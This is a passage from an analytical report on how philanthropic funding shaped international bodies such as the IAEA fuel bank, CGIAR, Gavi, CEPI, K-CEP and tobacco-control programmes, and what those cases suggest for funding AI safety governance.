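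NTI replies that the bank removes an excuse, because once any country in good standing can get fuel, other governments have more reason to doubt one that still insists on its own plant. This is a fair point, but it is weaker because the bank is not the only backup supply. Russia's reserve was already open, and the United States has had one of about 230 tonnes since 2011. The IAEA's bank adds a real but probably small benefit, since its stock belongs to no government and may reassure a country that trusts neither Russia nor the United States.

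Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections department, questioned in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009) whether the bank would work even for a country that wanted to use it. Under the plan, the agency's director general had to decide whether a supplier had cut a country off for political reasons or over an ordinary commercial dispute. But the IAEA doesn't know what private fuel contracts contain, and arbitrators can take years to settle such disputes. No country has made a request so far, so nobody knows how quickly the director general could decide.

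Goldschmidt also thought the draft rules were too weak because they admitted countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and set no conditions on safety. The board's final version addressed much of this by requiring countries to have comprehensive safeguards and follow the agency's safety standards. It did not adopt his suggestion to require an Additional Protocol, so a country could still qualify even if inspectors had limited means of finding undeclared nuclear work there.

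GAO's complaint that the bank had no long-term funding plan is now somewhat weaker. In 2019 the IAEA said the donations totaled $150 million and would cover the estimated costs of 20 years of operation (AKIpress, 2019). The money should last until about 2039, after which the bank will need new voluntary contributions, because member states were unwilling to raise the agency's regular budget to pay for it.

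In 2026 the bank gained a possible use that nobody had planned, as support for Kazakhstan's offer to take Iran's enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reach an agreement. *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* (Rozanskij, 2026) reports that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, cited the fuel bank as a reason to think the material would be safe in Kazakhstan. However, the bank is allowed to hold only low-enriched uranium, so Iran's stock would need a new legal agreement and different storage. As of late May 2026, Iran had not agreed to give it up. If it does, Kazakhstan's years of working with the IAEA might prove more useful than the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

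### Choosing the conditions for an AI pledge

For a donor deciding what a pledge should require, the IAEA's fuel bank is a more useful precedent than its inspectors, whom people usually have in mind when they call for an "IAEA for AI". Buffett's conditions tested whether governments would pay for the bank and vote for it, but not whether any country would change its behavior. Governments met the conditions partly by ensuring that no country had to change its behavior.

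The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a foundation offers $50 million for an international centre to test frontier models, provided that governments add $100 million and vote to create it. Some governments agree only if no company has to submit a model. If the centre is created on those terms, the foundation would owe it $50 million even though companies might not submit any models for it to test.

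It could prevent this by adding a condition about conduct. For example, the pledge might take effect only once companies responsible for most frontier models had signed agreements giving the centre access before release. That would lower the chance of success, perhaps by a lot, and too strict a condition would end the project. A requirement to give up enrichment would almost certainly have lost the fuel bank its majority. But if the pledge fails, the donor loses little more than staff time, whereas if it succeeds on weak terms, the donor spends the full $50 million. A donor who cares about conduct should therefore accept a lower chance of success to get such a condition, and settle its wording before governments start to bargain over it.

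## Founding a new body and passing it to governments

Warren Buffett asked governments to pay for a uranium reserve before it existed. A donor can also build the body first and ask governments to take over the cost once it has produced results. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations did this with CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, and the Gates Foundation did much the same with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. CEPI, which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases, fits this pattern only partly, because governments supplied more than half of its money from the start.

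| | CGIAR | Gavi | CEPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First centre in 1960, network in 1971 | 2000 | 2017 |
| Foundation money at the start | About $6 million a year by 1971 | $750 million over five years | About $200 million of the first $460 million |
| Legal form | An informal group of donors; each centre is a separate legal body | At first a partnership with staff at UNICEF, now a Swiss foundation | An association under Norwegian law |
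| Foundation votes | Originally the same standing as any other donor; one of 22 council seats in 2011 | One of 27 | Four of 12, shared with government donors |
| Government money later | Most of it within a few years | Most of it; Gates pledged about 18% of the 2025 round | Most of it |

### Research centres that governments would not fund

The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began breeding crops in Mexico in 1943. The foundation's scientists, including Norman Borlaug, developed short wheat plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Mexican farmers received the new varieties in 1961, and wheat yields doubled in seven years, according to CGIAR's official history, *The CGIAR at 40* (2012).

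The foundation wanted to repeat this with rice in Asia. It first planned to build a research institute and have the main rice-growing countries pay the running costs, but they weren't interested. The Ford Foundation had money and had worked in Asian villages, though not in plant science. One of its vice presidents, Forrest Hill, took the same commuter train as Rockefeller's George Harrar, and the two agreed that Ford would pay for the buildings and Rockefeller for the scientists and the running costs.

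The International Rice Research Institute started on those terms in the Philippines in 1960. Six years later it released IR8, a short, high-yielding rice. By the mid-1970s, such varieties grew on almost 30% of the rice land in India and about 65% in the Philippines.

The two foundations then set up a wheat and maize centre in Mexico and centres for tropical farming in Nigeria and Colombia. By 1971 each foundation was spending $3 million a year on the four centres. The centres' core budgets came to $10 million, and planners expected them to reach $16 million by 1975. Hardin's *From the Archives* puts the foundations' spending at only $2.3 million in 1969, perhaps because the centres in Nigeria and Colombia had barely started. On either figure, costs were growing faster than the foundations could afford.

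### How the foundations handed over the bill

In April 1969 Harrar, by then Rockefeller's president, invited the heads of the main aid agencies to a conference at Bellagio. Hardin, who attended for the Ford Foundation, counts 16 aid officials and eight food production experts. The experts reported that rice research had earned returns of more than 50%. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said he would help them raise the money if their centres could produce returns like that.

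John Hannah, the head of USAID, the American aid agency, suggested that the United States might give a dollar for every three from other donors. This was a matching offer like Buffett's, but from a government. The offer also served as a warning to the other donors that the United States would pay no more than a quarter of the total.

Settling the details took two more years. McNamara wrote to the UN's food and development agencies in October 1969 to propose a joint programme, and three more conferences followed. Officials argued over whether the World Bank or the food agency should lead, whether donors should pool their money and what role the foundations should keep. The World Bank's board needed a good deal of persuading. Meanwhile the foundations kept doing the staff work and prepared four of the five studies of possible new centres.

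CGIAR held its first formal meeting in May 1971. Of the 28 delegations, 17 were ready to join, including the two foundations. Members took on very few obligations. The group had no legal existence and made decisions by consensus, and each donor chose which centres to support and how much to give. Every centre kept its own board and legal status. A committee of scientists, half of them from developing countries, advised the donors on what research to fund. Five developing countries had places in the group without having to pay.

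Contributions to CGIAR rose from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980. During the 1970s the United States gave $134.7 million, the Rockefeller Foundation $22.8 million and the Ford Foundation $21.6 million. These two founders together gave about a tenth of what the ten largest donors contributed, and in the 1980s neither was among the top ten. Their influence fell as well. Harrar had sat on the first advisory committee, but by 2011 CGIAR had a formal council, and the Gates Foundation was the only private foundation on it.

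The countries that stood to gain most from crop research turned down a rice institute in the 1950s, before it had any results. The World Bank and 14 other newcomers later joined a network that already had IR8 and Borlaug's wheat. The foundations' 11 years of spending probably explain much of the difference, especially since McNamara made his offer conditional on the returns. Governments might still have paid for crop research without the foundations, since aid agencies were already worried about famine.

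CGIAR's loose design made joining easy but caused problems later. In the early decades, donors let the centres decide how to spend about 70% of their money. That share eventually fell to about 30%, and the rest was earmarked. The advisory committee lost much of its authority because donors no longer funded what it recommended. Around 2010, CGIAR set up a common fund and a formal consortium, roughly as McNamara had suggested in his 1969 letter.

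### What the crop research was worth

*The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) estimates that CGIAR's research has produced about $10 of benefits for each dollar spent. It puts total spending over five decades at about $60 billion in present value, which adds interest to past spending so that money from different years is comparable. At 3% interest, a dollar spent in 1972 counts as about $4.10 in 2020, and at 5% as about $10.40. The benefits grow with interest too, but they arrive years after the spending, so a higher rate lowers the ratio.

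The journal version, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022), describes three ways of reaching the figure. The first converts the results of every known study that estimated a return on CGIAR research, or on public farm research in poorer countries, into benefit-cost ratios and analyses them together. The second looks separately at nine studies of very large benefits, and the third credits CGIAR with a share of the growth in farm productivity. All three gave a ratio of around 10 to 1.

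The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Economists are more likely to study a famous rice variety than a breeding programme that came to nothing, and the nine large studies are successes by definition. National breeders, irrigation and fertiliser also helped raise harvests, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to CGIAR. Moreover, the report's sponsor, as its summary of the findings acknowledges, was the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which campaigns for more public spending on farm research.

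Some harms are also hard to express in a ratio. Hardin recalls that participants at Bellagio feared the new crops would widen the gap between small farmers and large landowners and wear out soil and water. In some places intensive cropping did deplete both. According to an assessment of world farming hosted by Weltagrarbericht, CGIAR itself organised most of the external reviews of its work in the 1990s, and these reviews didn't fully address its critics' more basic questions.

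*Benefit–cost analysis of increased funding for agricultural research and development* (Rosegrant 2023) reports an even higher ratio, 33 to 1. But that figure comes from a model of future spending, and the Gates Foundation, a large CGIAR donor, paid for the study.

The benefits would still exceed the costs even if the true ratio were a third of Alston's. But the ratio is an average that includes the extraordinary early successes, so a donor can't use it to estimate what the next dollar would achieve. It also doesn't separate the two foundations' contribution from that of the governments, which paid for most of the work.

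### Gavi's founding pledge and its board

Progress on childhood vaccination had stalled by the late 1990s. In low-income countries, 59% of children were vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in both 1990 and 2000, according to the Center for Global Development. Newer vaccines against pneumonia and severe diarrhoea cost far more than the old ones or weren't yet on the market.

In November 1999, the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years to Gavi, which started work two months later. Gavi buys vaccines in bulk, and each country's health service gives them to children. WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank were partners from the beginning, so Gavi, unlike the crop centres, never had to win them over.

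In its early years Gavi had a small secretariat at UNICEF's offices in Geneva, while a separate charity held the money. The two later merged into a foundation under Swiss law with privileges similar to those of an international organisation.

The merged body's board was designed with 27 votes. Donor governments have five, and governments that receive vaccines have five. The Gates Foundation, WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank have one each. Campaign groups share one vote, as do research institutes, vaccine makers from rich countries and vaccine makers from developing countries. The other nine votes belong to independent members with no stake in Gavi's work. The Gates Foundation therefore cannot outvote any other member, though critics argue that its money gives it more influence than its vote does.

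Gavi's board has two seats for vaccine makers, so companies that sell to Gavi help to govern it. This is a conflict of interest, but the companies also know how much vaccine they can produce and when. An AI testing body might want AI companies on its board for similar reasons, though the conflict would be worse because the companies would be helping to run a body that judges their products.

Gavi also hands vaccine costs over from its donors to the countries it helps. The Center for Policy Impact in Global Health's *Health Aid in Transition* (2019) describes how a country's share of these costs rises gradually under a set policy. Once the country's income passes a threshold, it has five years to take over the full cost.

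This has gone fairly well so far. Immunization Economics' *Most countries successfully maintained or further improved key outcomes* compared countries that had left the programme with estimates of how they would have done had they stayed, and most held steady or improved. Countries with weak governments and unstable vaccination rates were at greater risk. Governments know the schedule years ahead, so their finance ministries can plan for it, which is harder when a foundation just announces that it is leaving.

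### Borrowing against future aid

Governments often find it easier to promise aid over 20 years than to pay it all at once. In 2006 Britain, France and several other countries set up the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which turns such promises into money that Gavi can spend immediately. The governments sign legally binding pledges to pay each year, and the facility sells bonds that those payments later repay. The first bond sale, in November 2006, raised $1 billion.

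Suppose a government promises $10 million a year for 20 years. If investors want 5% interest, the facility can raise

$10 million × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $125 million

straight away. The government pays $200 million in all, so about $75 million goes on interest. The actual facility borrows less than the full value of its pledges, so that it can repay investors even if some payments fall short.

Paying that interest makes sense only if vaccinating children now does more good than vaccinating them later. It often does, since a child who catches measles in 2007 gains nothing from a vaccine in 2017. But the facility creates no new aid, and pledges that governments have already turned into bonds can't pay for vaccines in the 2020s.

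An AI safety body could have an equally good reason to spend early, because AI systems are improving quickly. But the bonds depend on binding pledges lasting many years from governments with good credit, and no AI safety body has such pledges. A foundation with a large shareholding can bring money forward more simply by selling shares.

### Did Gavi raise vaccination rates?

Two studies reached very different conclusions about Gavi's effect. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) found large gains in both vaccination and child survival. *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) found that most of Gavi's aid for cheap, existing vaccines made little difference.

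Jaupart and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2016 to compare 51 countries that were always eligible for Gavi's help with 37 somewhat richer ones that never were. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as climate, but it works only if outcomes in both groups would have changed in parallel without Gavi. To check this, they compared the groups' trends before 2000 and found no significant difference.

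By this method, Gavi raised coverage of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DPT) by about 12 percentage points, from a starting level of 71%. Measles coverage rose by about 9 points. Deaths before age five fell by about 12 per 1,000 births, against an average of 101 before Gavi existed.

Dykstra and colleagues instead compared countries just above and just below Gavi's income limit, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. At first, only countries with an income of up to $1,000 per person in 1998 could apply. Bolivia, at $1,010, had to wait until its income fell to $990 in 2002. Countries this close to the limit should be much alike, so a sudden jump in vaccination at the limit is probably due to Gavi.

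The 2015 working paper *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* found almost no jump in vaccination for the cheap vaccines. Around the eligibility line, Gavi sent enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75% of infants, but vaccination rose by less than 10 percentage points. Many governments already bought the DPT vaccine, which cost about 10 cents per child in 2001. The paper suggests that they cut their own purchases once free doses arrived, because otherwise they would have had more vaccine than children.

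The spending figures fit this account. In eligible countries, governments' own spending on immunisation fell from an average of 16 cents per person in 2006–2010 to 9 cents in 2012, while money from other sources rose from 36 cents to 45. The drop isn't proof by itself, because the list of eligible countries changed in between. The Center for Global Development's *Understanding Gavi’s Impact on Vaccination Rates* calls the result "partially good news". A ministry that saves money on vaccines can spend it on clinics, though it can also spend it elsewhere.

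The two results differ partly because the studies cover different countries. A test at the income line measures Gavi's effect on its richest recipients, which needed it least. Dykstra and colleagues say that the poorest countries may have gained more, and that Gavi may have lowered vaccine prices for everyone.

Jaupart and colleagues think the number of countries matters more. So few countries lie close to the line that a real gain can be impossible to tell from chance. When they selected countries the way Dykstra's team had, they still found significant gains with their own method, about half as large as before. That is compatible with the Dykstra study, which could rule out that every dose reached a child who would otherwise have gone without, but could not rule out a modest improvement.

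The economists' larger estimates may also partly reflect other causes. Very poor countries received debt relief and other health aid at around the same time, and places with low vaccination rates may have been catching up anyway. Controlling for debt relief and other aid changed the estimates little. But leaving out countries that started with vaccination rates below 60% reduced the estimated DPT gain from 12 points to 7. Controlling for schooling, urban growth and political rights also gave a gain of about 7 points.

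The mortality result is even less certain, because among countries with similar incomes the fall in deaths was much smaller and not statistically significant. *Saving children's lives through interventions* (Maruta and Afoakwah, 2023) used a similar method and also found fewer child deaths, with larger effects in poorer countries. Either Gavi helped the poorest countries most, or part of the fall in deaths there had other causes.

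Shastry and Tortorice (2025), in *Effective Health Aid*, avoided some of these problems by using differences in when Gavi began supporting each vaccine in each country. They estimate that its support raised coverage by 2 to 5 percentage points on average, and by 10 to 20 percentage points for newer vaccines. Child deaths from related causes fell by one per 1,000 births, or about 1.5 million lives saved at a cost of roughly $9,000 each.

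Jaupart and colleagues had put the cost at $118 per life saved. That is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of about nine million lives saved, which would imply a total cost of $1.1 billion, because Gavi had already paid out about $7 billion by early 2015. The $9,000 figure is more believable, and it is still cheap for saving a child's life. It makes sense that the newer vaccines did better, since few of these governments would have bought them without help.

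The two studies give donors reason to consider what would have happened without their gift. Gavi delivered its doses in both, but where governments were already paying for the same thing, many of those doses replaced others. Donors could not have learned this from the delivery records alone.

### What CEPI had ready

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Scientists had developed a promising vaccine about ten years earlier, but development stopped because no company expected to make money from it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) started in January 2017 to pay for such vaccines. The Gates Foundation and the British medical charity Wellcome gave about $100 million each, and Norway, Japan and Germany supplied the rest, $260 million. CEPI's board has 12 voting members, of whom eight are independent and four represent donors.

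When COVID-19 appeared three years later, CEPI had research contracts but no licensed vaccine. Several of the contracts were for vaccines against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, and one of these supported the Oxford team that later developed the AstraZeneca vaccine. CEPI had also paid for methods that would let scientists adapt a vaccine quickly to an unknown virus.

CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 projects on January 23, 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. In one, CEPI paid about $1 million towards Moderna's first batch of vaccine for human trials. The University of Queensland abandoned the second because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests, and the third, from the American company Inovio, never reached the market. CEPI later committed almost $400 million each to the Oxford–AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines,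 and regulators approved both.

This is a good record for a young body, though CEPI can't take all the credit for the vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without CEPI's money, and the American government spent far more on Moderna than CEPI did. AstraZeneca also had British government support and would probably have gone ahead without CEPI. CEPI's clearest contribution was a few weeks' head start and money for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

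### Why COVAX fell short

In 2020 CEPI, Gavi and WHO set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries could buy through it with their own money, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, mainly to protect the most vulnerable fifth of each country's population. It delivered a little over 900 million.

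Rich governments had bought most of the early supply directly from the manufacturers. COVAX then depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped exports for much of 2021 while it dealt with its own outbreak. CEPI's small payment to Moderna gave it hardly any influence over where the doses went, and Moderna didn't agree to supply COVAX until May 2021.

Vaccine shortages in Africa soon gave way to weak demand, according to Marginal Revolution's *GAVI's Ill-Advised Venture Into African Industrial Policy* (2025). The blog quotes researchers who blame limited political commitment, low fear of the disease, too few trained staff and other outbreaks that competed for attention. Some doses would therefore have gone unused even if deliveries had arrived on time.

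COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses, two years late, and closed at the end of 2023. Gavi, which helped run the scheme, estimates that it prevented about 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Even a much lower figure would be a large achievement, but doses that arrived in 2022 were worth less than they would have been a year earlier because many people had already caught the virus.

### When governments cut back

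CGIAR, Gavi and CEPI all depend on government aid budgets, and several of the largest donors have been cutting theirs. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 and ended many of the grants that CGIAR's centres relied on. The United States was CGIAR's largest donor in the 2000s, giving $608 million over the decade. *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program* (Horn-Muller, 2026) describes a similar retreat at USAID's own farm research laboratories, which were meant to benefit the world. CGIAR still listed 13 centres in 2026, so the network has survived the US withdrawal so far.

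Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030, but donors pledged a little over $9 billion at its conference in June 2025. The Biden administration had promised about $1.6 billion, but the new American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the conference that the United States would give nothing more until Gavi had earned back public trust. That decision accounts for more than half of the gap. The Gates Foundation pledged $1.6 billion, so it would have had to double its gift to replace the American money.

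Britain, one of CEPI's main supporters, is now reducing its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. CEPI had trouble raising money even before this cut. In March 2022, while the pandemic was still going on, it asked for $3.5 billion and raised about $1.5 billion.

A handover therefore moves the risk from the foundation to taxpayers without removing it. By the time governments withdraw, the body may have grown far too large for its founder to fund. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations, for example, could not have rescued CGIAR after the mid-1970s. To prepare for a withdrawal, a founder could keep a reserve large enough to pay the core staff while the body looks for other donors.

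### Delivering a product and changing a rule

CGIAR and Gavi reached the fifth level of success, a fall in the risk itself, while relying little on the fourth. A farmer who plants better rice gets a bigger harvest whether or not the government changes any law, and a vaccinated child is safer even if the neighbouring country does nothing. Each additional farmer who plants the rice or child who is vaccinated adds to the benefit, and hardly anybody loses enough to resist.

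Experienced people ran COVAX, and it eventually had plenty of money to buy vaccines. It fell short of its target when success depended on rich governments leaving some of the early doses for others and on India allowing exports, and it had no power over either decision. The organisations that ran it did much better at delivering vaccines that other governments weren't competing for.

Most of what people want from international AI safety governance is more like those decisions than like a vaccine. If five companies build the most capable models and four agree not to release a dangerous one, the fifth can still cause the harm, and it gains customers by refusing. Jaupart and colleagues caution that Gavi isn't necessarily a template for other fields, because vaccines benefit everyone and gain a lot from international coordination.

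Some AI safety work does resemble a product. A foundation could pay for a centre that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, or better ways to protect model weights from theft, and gives them to any company or government that wants them. Each company could adopt these on its own. The proposed Global Fund for AI would also supply products, though mostly computing and training rather than safety tools.

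Gavi has also used its vaccines to change what governments do. Countries that want them have to pay a rising share of the cost and add them to their national programmes, and most have complied. An AI centre could similarly offer its best tests only to companies that publish the results. But Gavi's terms work because poor countries need its money. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can write its own tests, so the centre would have far less bargaining power.

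Handing an AI safety centre to governments may also be harder than handing over the crop centres. McNamara could see wheat and rice harvests rising, but it is hard to see the accidents that safety tests prevent. CEPI is the nearest comparison because it also protects against something rare, and governments gave it less than half of what it asked for while a pandemic was still going on. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations paid for the rice institute for 11 years before other donors took over, and the founder of an AI centre should budget for at least 11 years too.

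## Paying for treaty talks and for carrying treaties out

CGIAR and Gavi could do most of their work without new international rules. Donors can also help governments agree on new rules, or pay for what governments must do to carry them out. The best-known attempt is a fund of about $52 million that a group of philanthropies offered in September 2016, three weeks before governments agreed to phase down a family of climate-warming refrigerants. Most developing countries accepted an early timetable, but there is little evidence that the fund persuaded them.

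### An offer three weeks before the deal

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In November 2015 the Protocol's members agreed to work towards an amendment on HFCs in 2016. The final talks were due in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

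Much of the argument was about the freeze date, the year when a developing country has to stop increasing its use of HFCs. An earlier date would prevent more warming but give factories less time to change over.

On September 22, 2016, US Secretary of State John Kerry hosted a meeting in New York where more than 100 governments called for an early freeze. Donors made two offers that day, according to the White House's *Leaders from 100+ Countries Call for Ambitious Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). Sixteen rich countries offered to add $27 million to the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, if governments adopted an amendment that year with an early enough freeze. Nineteen foundations and wealthy individuals, including Bill Gates and the Hewlett Foundation, offered $53 million to make cooling in developing countries more energy-efficient. Later accounts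 of the second offer differ slightly. Pera's *The Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program (K-CEP)* (2017) gives $52 million from 18 foundations, and Sea Change Foundation's *Kigali Cooling Energy Efficiency Program* gives $51 million.

The donors chose efficiency because an air conditioner warms the climate through the electricity it uses as well as the refrigerant it leaks. Manufacturers would have to redesign their products for new refrigerants anyway. The amendment could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and Cool Coalition (2022) cites research suggesting that better efficiency could double this.

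Only the governments' $27 million came with a clear public condition. The donors' press release, in CIFF's *Reducing super climate pollutants* (2016), describes a fund for developing countries but doesn't name a freeze date they had to accept. In the programme's first annual report (K-CEP (2018)), however, Erin Rogers of the Hewlett Foundation recalls promising the donors' money in Kigali to countries that agreed to phase down HFCs rapidly. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $3 million, says in *ClimateWorks Foundation — Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program* (2017) that it wanted to give developing countries an incentive to accept a more ambitious timetable.

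It was a small incentive. Divided equally among the 147 developing countries in the Protocol, $53 million comes to about $360,000 each.

### Which governments moved, and why

Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on the morning of October 15, after negotiating all night. Rich countries agreed to start cutting HFCs from 2019. Most developing countries, including China, the largest producer, accepted a freeze from 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf states got until 2028, according to IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*.

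Many of the countries that accepted the 2024 date had already called for an early one. All 54 African countries, Chile and Colombia were in the New York coalition on the day the donors announced their money. Argentina joined that morning, and China repeated an earlier promise to help, according to IGSD's *Philanthropic group launches world's largest energy efficiency investment* (2016). Some of these governments may have known about the money in advance, since Sea Change says it was responding to requests from developing countries. If so, the offer could have helped hold the coalition together, but no published account names a government that changed its position because of it.

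India's change of position is the best documented. It had wanted to start cutting HFCs 15 years after rich countries did. Down To Earth's *Differentiated and legally binding* reports that about a year before the Kigali meeting, India began offering to move faster if rich countries did too. Days before the meeting, it offered to move its baseline, the years used to calculate how much HFC a country may consume, from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026. In return, it wanted deeper cuts from rich countries and more finance and technology. Kerry and India's environment minister, Anil Dave, settled the terms on the last day.

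Down To Earth also attributes India's choice of dates to patents. Honeywell and DuPont had patented the main new substitutes, and India wanted to wait until those patents expired in India, between 2026 and 2028. This account does not cite the philanthropies' offer as a factor. India ended up on the later timetable, so the offer wasn't enough to secure the early freeze from the country where it might have mattered most.

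Durwood Zaelke, who runs an American advocacy group and campaigned for the amendment, called the combined $80 million "a great boost to achieving success in Kigali" when donors announced it. After the talks, he credited persistent negotiators and a willingness to make exceptions, such as one for Gulf states worried about how substitutes would perform in extreme heat, in IISD's *Durwood Zaelke Talks HFCs, Kigali and Multilateralism*. He didn't mention the philanthropic fund there, though he had no obvious reason to play down its role, since it later supported a project his group led in China.

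The pledge was probably a useful addition to a deal that governments had been preparing for years. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed to work together on HFCs in 2013. Pera, who ran the ClimateWorks Foundation, writes that it and two other foundations had also invested for several years in creating the opportunity, and claims only that the 2016 announcement "set a positive tone of ambition". The earlier grants may well have done more than the pledge, though nobody has published a comparison.

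### How the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program spent the money

The donors pooled their money in the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program (K-CEP), which opened in March 2017 with a small staff at ClimateWorks. In its first year it committed about $30 million and awarded more than $22 million of that. UN organisations and the World Bank received 48% of the awards, and organisations and individuals in developing countries received 30%.

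The grants paid for national cooling plans, training for officials and help with drafting minimum efficiency standards. In Bangladesh, the Multilateral Fund was already paying to convert a refrigerator factory to a less harmful refrigerant. K-CEP added money for engineering advice so the new models would also use less electricity.

K-CEP largely kept to the bargain Rogers described. Its first list of national projects includes none of the ten countries on the later timetable, although their officials could attend K-CEP's training. India became a focus only in a second phase that began in 2021, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* (2021).

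By 2021 K-CEP had funded work in 57 countries and supported "the proposal, adoption, or implementation" of 21 appliance standards, according to ClimateWorks' *Celebrating the successes of the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program*. The 21 include both standards in force and standards that had only been proposed. ClimateWorks expects the programme to prevent 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and regards 2.4 billion tonnes as locked in.

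If K-CEP spent about $50 million, 4.2 billion tonnes works out at roughly one cent per tonne. That leaves out most of the cost, because governments had to pass and enforce the standards, and manufacturers and their customers had to pay for better machines. The total is about 6% of the 70 billion tonnes that EIA's *Historic global deal to cut super-pollutant HFC gases* projected from the amendment itself. This is far short of the doubling of the treaty's benefit that donors talked about in 2016, though one fund could hardly have achieved that alone.

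The investment claims need similar care. *Financing the Transition to Efficient, Climate-Friendly Cooling for All* (2022), from the Clean Cooling Collaborative (as K-CEP was renamed in 2021), says that $10 million in grants "influenced" more than $600 million of investment. The six recipients included the World Bank and a large Chinese bank, which might have financed some of these projects anyway.

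K-CEP announced an independent evaluation in 2018, but it doesn't appear to have published one covering the whole programme. Outside consultants did evaluate Cooling for All, a campaign for wider access to cooling that K-CEP supported. *Cooling for All Evaluation* (Michaelis and Radevsky, 2021) concluded that the campaign had contributed to stronger standards in at least four developing countries and to more than $100 million of investment. The campaign made little progress towards its goals for women.

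The evaluation drew on 28 interviews and a survey. The campaign's staff drew up the first list of people to interview, and only 130 of the 1,890 people invited by email completed the survey. People who had found the campaign useful were probably more likely to answer, so the evaluation may be too favourable.

On the five levels, K-CEP produced its intended output and probably contributed to some new efficiency standards, which are governance outcomes. The amendment is a much larger governance outcome. By October 2025, 169 countries had ratified it, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Pakistan joins global effort against climate change* (2025). Most of the credit belongs to the governments that negotiated the amendment and the people who had spent years preparing for it.

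### Keeping the climate secretariat running

Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, has supported climate treaties without asking for new rules. The UN climate secretariat organises the annual climate talks and collects countries' reports on their emissions. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, Bloomberg's foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, committed about $15 million to the secretariat between 2017 and 2020, according to The Hill's *Bloomberg charity to cover UN funds revoked with Paris Agreement withdrawal*.

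Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. Within days Bloomberg promised that his foundation and other American donors would again cover the US share of the secretariat's budget and US emissions reporting (Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UN Special Envoy Michael R. Bloomberg Announces Effort*). That share is usually 22%, according to Dawn's *Billionaire offers to fund UN climate body after US exit* (2025). Bloomberg gave no figure, but the American contribution for 2024 was €7.2 million, or about $7.4 million.

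In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention itself. A country owes no further dues once it leaves, so the remaining members may have to decide whether to divide the American share among themselves or keep relying on donors.

As with Turner and the UN's dues, the risk is that the government leaves the bill to the donor. So far, that hasn't happened permanently. StratNews Global's *Bloomberg Philanthropy To Cover US Climate Dues After Paris Exit* reports that the United States paid its full contribution for 2024, along with €3.4 million in arrears from 2010 to 2023. But it did so under President Biden, who supported the Paris Agreement.

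Bloomberg's gifts helped with operation, the second of the five levels, and he didn't intend them to do more. Keeping the office open is worth a few million dollars a year if governments are going to need it for later talks. A donor who paid for staff at the UN's AI panel would be doing much the same thing, and shouldn't expect new rules as a result.

### Paying for tobacco laws

Bloomberg has spent far more on carrying out a treaty. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as advertising bans and health warnings, but each country has to pass its own laws. Bloomberg started a programme in 2006 with $125 million to help low- and middle-income countries, where most smokers live, do this. His foundation has since committed more than $1.5 billion. The money pays for lawyers who help draft laws, groups that campaign for them and surveys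 that track smoking.

With Bloomberg's support, WHO reduced the convention's main demands in 2008 to six measures: monitoring tobacco use, smoke-free public places, help with quitting, warnings, advertising bans and higher taxes. By WHO's count, the number of people covered by at least one of these measures at the recommended standard rose from about 1 billion in 2007 to 6.1 billion in 2025. But only four countries had all six at that standard, and 40 had none.

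It is much less clear that the convention has reduced smoking. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019), Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues used figures on cigarette consumption in 71 countries, which they had collected for *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (2019). They first checked whether the trend changed after 2003. They then used the earlier figures to forecast consumption without the convention and compared this with actual consumption.

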